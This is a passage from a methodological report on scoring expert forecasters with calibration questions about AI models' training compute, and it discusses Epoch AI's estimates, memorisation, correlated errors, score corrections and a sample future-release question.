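An organiser might not suspect the database when experts fail this test, because experts often fail it even when the answers are reliable. Hanea and Nane report that 73% of 322 experts in studies before 2006 scored below 0.05. Well-calibrated experts scored against Likely entries fail at almost the same rate.

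### Remembering the published figure

If an expert remembers Epoch AI's figure for each model and centres every interval on it, the intervals will always contain the reference value, whatever the true compute. If small rounding differences put five of ten entries just below the expert's medians and five just above, the four bins hold 0, 5, 5 and 0 entries. I is then ln(0.5 ÷ 0.45), or 0.105, and the score is 0.55. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, for a split of 1, 4, 4 and 1.

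The same expert can also narrow the intervals at no risk. If the panel's answers span four orders of magnitude on a logarithmic scale, cutting the intervals from a factor of 3 either way to a factor of 1.1 would raise the expert's information score from about 1.0 to 3.2. The product that determines the expert's weight would more than triple.

But an expert who knows the database by heart can pass or fail the test depending on how they round. If they give the exact published figure as the median every time, all ten entries fall in the second bin, because the usual rule puts a value equal to the median in the lower bin. The score is then 0.001. Hanea and Nane give a milder example, in which changing four medians to match the true values exactly lowers an expert's score from 0.83 to 0.39.

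Hanea and Nane say that calibration questions should make experts combine several uncertainties, as the target questions do, and not only test their memory of facts. An expert who estimates GPT-4's training compute from a rumoured cluster, a plausible utilization and a guess at the training time is combining uncertainties in this way. An expert who only remembers the figure of 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP is not, but may write down the same three quantiles.

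The organiser can at least stop people from looking up the answers. Hanea and Nane advise having a facilitator on the call during the calibration questions if experts answer remotely and the answers already exist. They also say the panel's background reading must not contain the answers. For compute questions, that rules out Epoch AI's database, though many experts will have used it for years. Asking each expert for a sentence of reasoning would help show whether they are estimating or remembering, but it wouldn't change the score.

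### Experts who help make the estimates

Some experts know the answers because they produced them. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting one or two specialists when writing calibration questions, but say these specialists cannot then serve on the panel. By the same reasoning, Epoch AI's staff should be excluded from questions whose answers come from Epoch AI's entries, as should outside analysts whose figures Epoch AI used. If a question concerns an entry that doesn't exist yet, staff could even affect the answer after submitting their own estimates.

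Excluding Epoch AI's staff would be a loss because the field is small. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) said that few people both know a risk area deeply and understand AI development well enough to give meaningful estimates. An organiser could instead score Epoch AI's staff on other subjects. Hanea and Nane consider calibration scores comparable between question sets if the sets have the same number of questions.

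### Errors shared across models

The failure rates in the table are calculated as if the errors in the reference values were independent. In practice, one wrong assumption can affect many entries at once. Suppose a method makes all ten estimates too high by a factor of 2 and has no other error. For the expert with factor-of-3 intervals, the expected counts in the four bins would be about 0, 1.5, 5.8 and 2.7. Actual counts of 0, 1, 6 and 3 would give a score of 0.011. Every expert on the panel would tend to miss in the same direction, which would look like a shared bias.

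Calleo shows that shared causes create problems even if all the answers are exact. Training compute depends on factors that affect many developers, such as chip supply, so an expert who misjudges one will be wrong about several models at once. Calleo simulated panels of six experts answering related questions. When the questions were most strongly related, 14.3% of well-calibrated experts scored below 0.05 with ten questions, and 39.1% did so with thirty.

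Extra questions about related quantities add little information. In three social science studies, Calleo estimates that sets of 18 to 21 questions were worth only 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, no number of them is worth more than about 15 independent ones. Compute questions could easily reach that correlation. With Confident entries and an expert whose own errors are independent, they would reach it if half the variance in the reference errors came from a common cause. Calleo's limit assumes correct reference values, so it is only a rough guide here.

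Calleo also proposes a correction that estimates how strongly the questions are related and lowers the effective number of questions to match. It brings most failure rates much closer to 5%. But if all the reference values are higher than an expert's medians, the correction can't distinguish bias in the expert from an error shared by the values, because every expert is scored against the same answers.

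### Asking what the database will show

When a model's true training compute is unknown, an organiser can ask experts to predict its database entry instead, for example "What training compute will Epoch AI's database show for this model on 30 June 2027?" Whatever number appears is correct by definition, as with Metaculus' question about the highest published estimate.

Cooke's method suits questions of this kind. *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, a study that used the method, describes the ideal calibration question as one whose answer is unknown now but will be known later. Hanea and Nane give the example of asking in November about vaccination rates that a World Health Organization report will publish in December. Like compute estimates, vaccination rates are estimates with errors, but organisers still treat the report as the answer. Experts also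 can't answer a question from memory if it is about an entry that doesn't exist yet.

There is also a practical argument for using imperfect questions like these. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* calls calibration against known answers a key unresolved challenge for the field. It adds that ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares people's forecasts with those of AI systems, doesn't yet cover the technical questions most relevant to AI risk. An organiser who rejects every imperfect question may have to weight all experts equally, including those whose intervals are far too narrow.

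A question about what Epoch AI's database lists tests how well an expert can predict Epoch AI's choices. For example, the database lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP, although Epoch AI's own hardware evidence points to about 2.6 × 10^26. An expert who trusts the hardware evidence and allows a factor of 3 either way would give a range of 8.7 × 10^25 to 7.8 × 10^26, which excludes the listed figure. To do well, the expert would have had to predict that Epoch AI would keep listing an estimate based on benchmark scores.

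An expert who knows that the answers are Epoch AI's estimates will give wider intervals. For a Likely entry, the right 90% interval covers both the expert's uncertainty about the true compute and Epoch AI's error, so it extends a factor of 13 either way instead of the factor of 3 that covers the expert's uncertainty alone. Someone who has studied Epoch AI's methods could give a narrower interval and earn more weight without knowing any more about AI development.

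Scoring experts against Epoch AI's estimates partly rewards familiarity with Epoch AI's habits, and how much this matters depends on the target questions. If the organiser wants to know the largest compute figure that Epoch AI will publish for 2028, predicting what Epoch AI will do is part of the task. But if the target is the chance that an AI system helps someone attack a power grid, that familiarity is irrelevant, and weights based on it would favour the wrong experts.

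Questions about the database can also end without an answer. Most of the closed models in Costa's audit had no compute value in the database, so the organiser needs to set a date after which a missing value cancels the question for everyone. That rule can distort the test, because the models that get estimates are likely to be better documented than those that don't.

### Correcting scores for the error

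Weather forecasters have a similar problem, because instruments don't measure the weather perfectly. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes that errors in the data used to check forecasts generally favour forecasts that are more spread out. The same would happen with compute. An expert scored against Likely entries would appear well calibrated if their intervals extended a factor of 13 either way, even if their actual uncertainty was only a factor of 3.

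*Properization* (2018) describes one remedy, which is to add the measurement error to the forecast before comparing it with the reference value. Experts would state their uncertainty about the true compute, and the organiser would widen each interval to allow for the reference error. An interval of a factor of 3 would become a factor of 4.7 for a Confident entry and 13 for a Likely one. Well-calibrated experts' 90% intervals, once widened, would contain the reference value 90% of the time.

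Unfortunately, overconfident experts would benefit too. A second expert might be no more accurate than the first but give intervals of only a factor of 1.5 either way. The table shows how often each expert's intervals would contain the reference value after the organiser widened them.

| Reference values | Well-calibrated expert | Overconfident expert |
|---|---|---|
| Exact (no widening) | 90% | 46% |
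| Confident | 90% | 78% |
| Likely | 90% | 87% |

If the answers came from Likely entries, the two experts would differ by about one hit in 30 questions. The correction keeps the organiser from penalising the good expert, but it also makes the bad one almost impossible to identify.

*Forecast evaluation with imperfect observations and imperfect models* (Naveau and Bessac, 2018) discusses a correction by Ferro that adjusts the score rather than the forecast. It subtracts the variance of the measurement error from the squared gap between the forecast and the observation. For the expert with factor-of-3 intervals and Likely entries, the average squared gap is 0.454, of which the reference error accounts for 0.370. The remaining 0.084 is the expert's own variance.

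This correction works on average, but ten questions are far too few. The average squared gap over ten entries has a standard error of about 0.20, more than twice the 0.084 that the organiser wants to measure. The corrected result would often be negative, which is impossible for a variance. Naveau and Bessac propose a version that gives steadier scores, but it requires knowing how the true values are distributed.

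In a study of prostate cancer treatment, *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments*, Grigore, Peters and colleagues (2016) asked six doctors one calibration question whose answer in the medical literature was uncertain. To account for that uncertainty, they drew a possible answer 10,000 times and each time gave a point to whichever doctor was closest. Each doctor's weight was their share of the points.

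Applied to compute, this method gives experts more equal weights as the reference value becomes less certain. Suppose two experts are almost sure that a model took 2 × 10^25 and 8 × 10^25 FLOP, respectively, and the published estimate is 2 × 10^25. The first expert would get all the weight if the estimate were exact, about 85% if it were Confident, and 69% if it were Likely. This is reasonable, but the method rewards experts for being close to the answer rather than for giving honest intervals.

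Grigore and colleagues also describe two earlier medical studies that show how fragile such weights can be. In one, four calibration questions produced such different results that the researchers chose equal weights. In the other, the weights would have given only 2 of 18 experts any influence on the combined answer.

An organiser could also lower the "calibration power", a setting in Cooke's software that scores the answers as if there were fewer questions. Treating ten questions as seven would raise the score for 2, 3, 2 and 3 from 0.014 to 0.059, just above the cut-off. But it would also raise the scores of overconfident experts. Hanea and Nane advise using the setting only to compare studies that had different numbers of questions.

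Some corrections depend on the size of the reference error, and Epoch AI's sources differ on that size. *Compute-intensive models*, an online copy of Epoch AI's entries that appears to date from early 2025, labels GPT-4 Speculative, but its notes give a 90% interval of 8.2 × 10^24 to 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP, or little more than a factor of two either way. The expert's factor-of-3 intervals would contain the reference value 38% of the time if the label is right and 81% if the notes are. An organiser who corrected for the wrong error size would introduce a new error.

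### Safer questions

Choosing more accurate reference values works better than correcting for inaccurate ones. If the reference error is one-third of the expert's, the expert's 90% intervals still contain the reference value 88% of the time, and the chance of a score below 0.05 rises only from 3% to 4%. For an expert whose 90% intervals extend a factor of 3 either way, the reference value's 90% interval would need to extend about a factor of 1.4 either way.

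Scoring experts who know more requires a more accurate reference value. If an expert can honestly give a range of a factor of 1.5 either way, the reference value needs to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.15. The estimate for Llama 3.1 405B meets even that standard, because the main correction to it, for attention, is about 4%.

Dropping weak entries means dropping most of the database's estimates for closed models. Keeping only those labelled Confident isn't enough, since their intervals extend a factor of 3. *Compute-intensive models* even gives Grok 3 that label, although the estimate relies partly on xAI's remarks. Filtering by estimation method is safer. The organiser can keep models whose developers reported the parameter and token counts and check those numbers in the original documents.

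Even an estimate labeled "High-precision" needs checking. Epoch AI calculated the training compute of Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, from its parameter and token counts, and Epoch AI's list of models above 10^25 FLOP labels the estimate "High-precision". But *Compute-intensive models* marks both counts as speculative. Epoch AI derived the token count, 8.35 trillion, from a claim that ByteDance had about 500 terabytes of data and used only a tenth of it.

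Experts could also rank models by training compute. If two Confident estimates differ by a factor of ten, there is a 99% chance that they are in the right order, compared with 88% for two Likely ones. But experts will find such a pair easy too, so their answers will reveal little about calibration. They would also give a probability for each ranking rather than three quantiles. Hanea and Nane advise against mixing the two formats in Cooke's method, and note that scoring probabilities reliably takes many more questions.

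Wide ranges have a similar weakness. An organiser might ask experts for the probability that a model's compute lies between 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, between 10^25 and 10^26, and so on. If the true figures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, about 23% of Confident estimates and 46% of Likely ones would still fall in the wrong range. Centring a range on a Confident estimate would cut the chance of an error to about 8%, but would give experts a hint about the answer.

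Settling on one snapshot of the estimates and one definition of training compute takes little effort and prevents disputes over revisions and over which stages of training count, but it doesn't make the estimates more accurate.

### Which models are usable

The table below sorts nine models for questions about pre-training compute. The figures for DBRX and Phi-3 medium use parameter and token counts from Tramel's *synthetic pretraining tracker*, last updated in February 2026. Most of the other figures come from Epoch AI's entries.

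| Model | Basis for the figure | Compute (FLOP) | Usable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion parameters, 15.6 trillion tokens | 3.8 × 10^25 | Yes, but many experts will remember it |
| Nemotron-4 340B | 340 billion parameters, 9 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10^25 | Yes |
| DBRX | 36 billion active parameters, 12 trillion tokens | 2.6 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Phi-3 medium | 14 billion parameters, 4.8 trillion tokens | 4.0 × 10^23 | Yes |
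| Grok-1 | 79 billion active parameters, tokens undisclosed | None | No |
| Doubao-pro | Unconfirmed parameter and token counts | 2.5 × 10^25 | No |
| GPT-4 | Leaked chip count and training time | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Benchmark scores | 3.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Grok 3 | Company remarks, chips and training time | 4.6 × 10^26 | No |

Nemotron-4 340B, which Nvidia released in 2024, is probably the best of these because it is less famous than Llama and Nvidia's report allows a second check. Nvidia used up to 6,144 H100s at 41% to 42% utilization, so 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP would have taken at least 12 weeks, a plausible length for a training run. *Compute-intensive models* notes that the last trillion of the model's 9 trillion training tokens may have been repeats, but this doesn't affect the compute total because the formula counts tokens processed.

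Grok-1 shows that open weights aren't enough, because xAI didn't disclose the token count.

All four usable models are open-weight, so the models with the most accurate reference values are also those whose answers experts can most easily look up or remember. They may also be a poor guide to how well experts judge closed models. Questions about Nemotron may be what Hanea and Nane call "adjacent" to a target question about OpenAI's next model, and they consider adjacent questions whose answers already exist a last resort. Questions about future releases have no answers to look up or remember, and they rank one category higher, as "reasonably desirable".

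### A sample question

The following question is about open-weight models that don't exist yet and doesn't use Epoch AI's compute estimates. An organiser would collect answers by 28 February 2027.

> What will be the largest pre-training compute, in FLOP, of any qualifying open-weight language model that Epoch AI's database lists with a publication date from 1 March to 31 May 2027? Compute is 6 times the number of parameters active for each token times the number of tokens processed in pre-training. Experts will give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. The organiser will save a copy of the database on 30 June 2027 and use it only to identify the models, so Epoch AI's compute estimates and confidence labels will not affect the answer. Parameter and token counts will come from the developers' own documents, saved on the same day. A model qualifies only if its developer gives a specific figure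 for both ("more than 15 trillion tokens" is not specific) and its training did not start from an earlier model's weights. Tokens count each time the model processes them, so two passes through 5 trillion tokens count as 10 trillion. Post-training, the generation of synthetic data, and abandoned runs do not count. If fewer than three models qualify, the organiser will cancel the question. Corrections that appear after 30 June 2027 will not change any scores. The organiser will not score answers from Epoch AI's staff, or from anyone who has worked on or seen unpublished details of a qualifying model.

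The formula defines the answer, so leaving out attention can't make the reference value wrong. A developer could still misreport a number, but that is a much smaller risk than an error in a leaked chip count. The organiser can settle the question within a day of saving the documents, without waiting for a published estimate.

Experts will have to judge which developers are about to release large open models, how big those models will be, and whether the developers will still disclose enough. Continued disclosure is uncertain. Ul Islam and Zaman found that Llama 3.1 scored higher than Llama 2 overall but lost credit for two criteria about its data. An expert who expects the largest model to be released without a token count should give a lower answer.

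One such question is too few to test calibration, and repeating it each quarter would produce the kind of related answers Calleo warns about. An organiser could use two or three compute questions on different subjects, such as the largest model from a Chinese developer or the median number of tokens per parameter. The rest of the set could cover published quantities, such as data-centre capacity, company revenue or benchmark scores.
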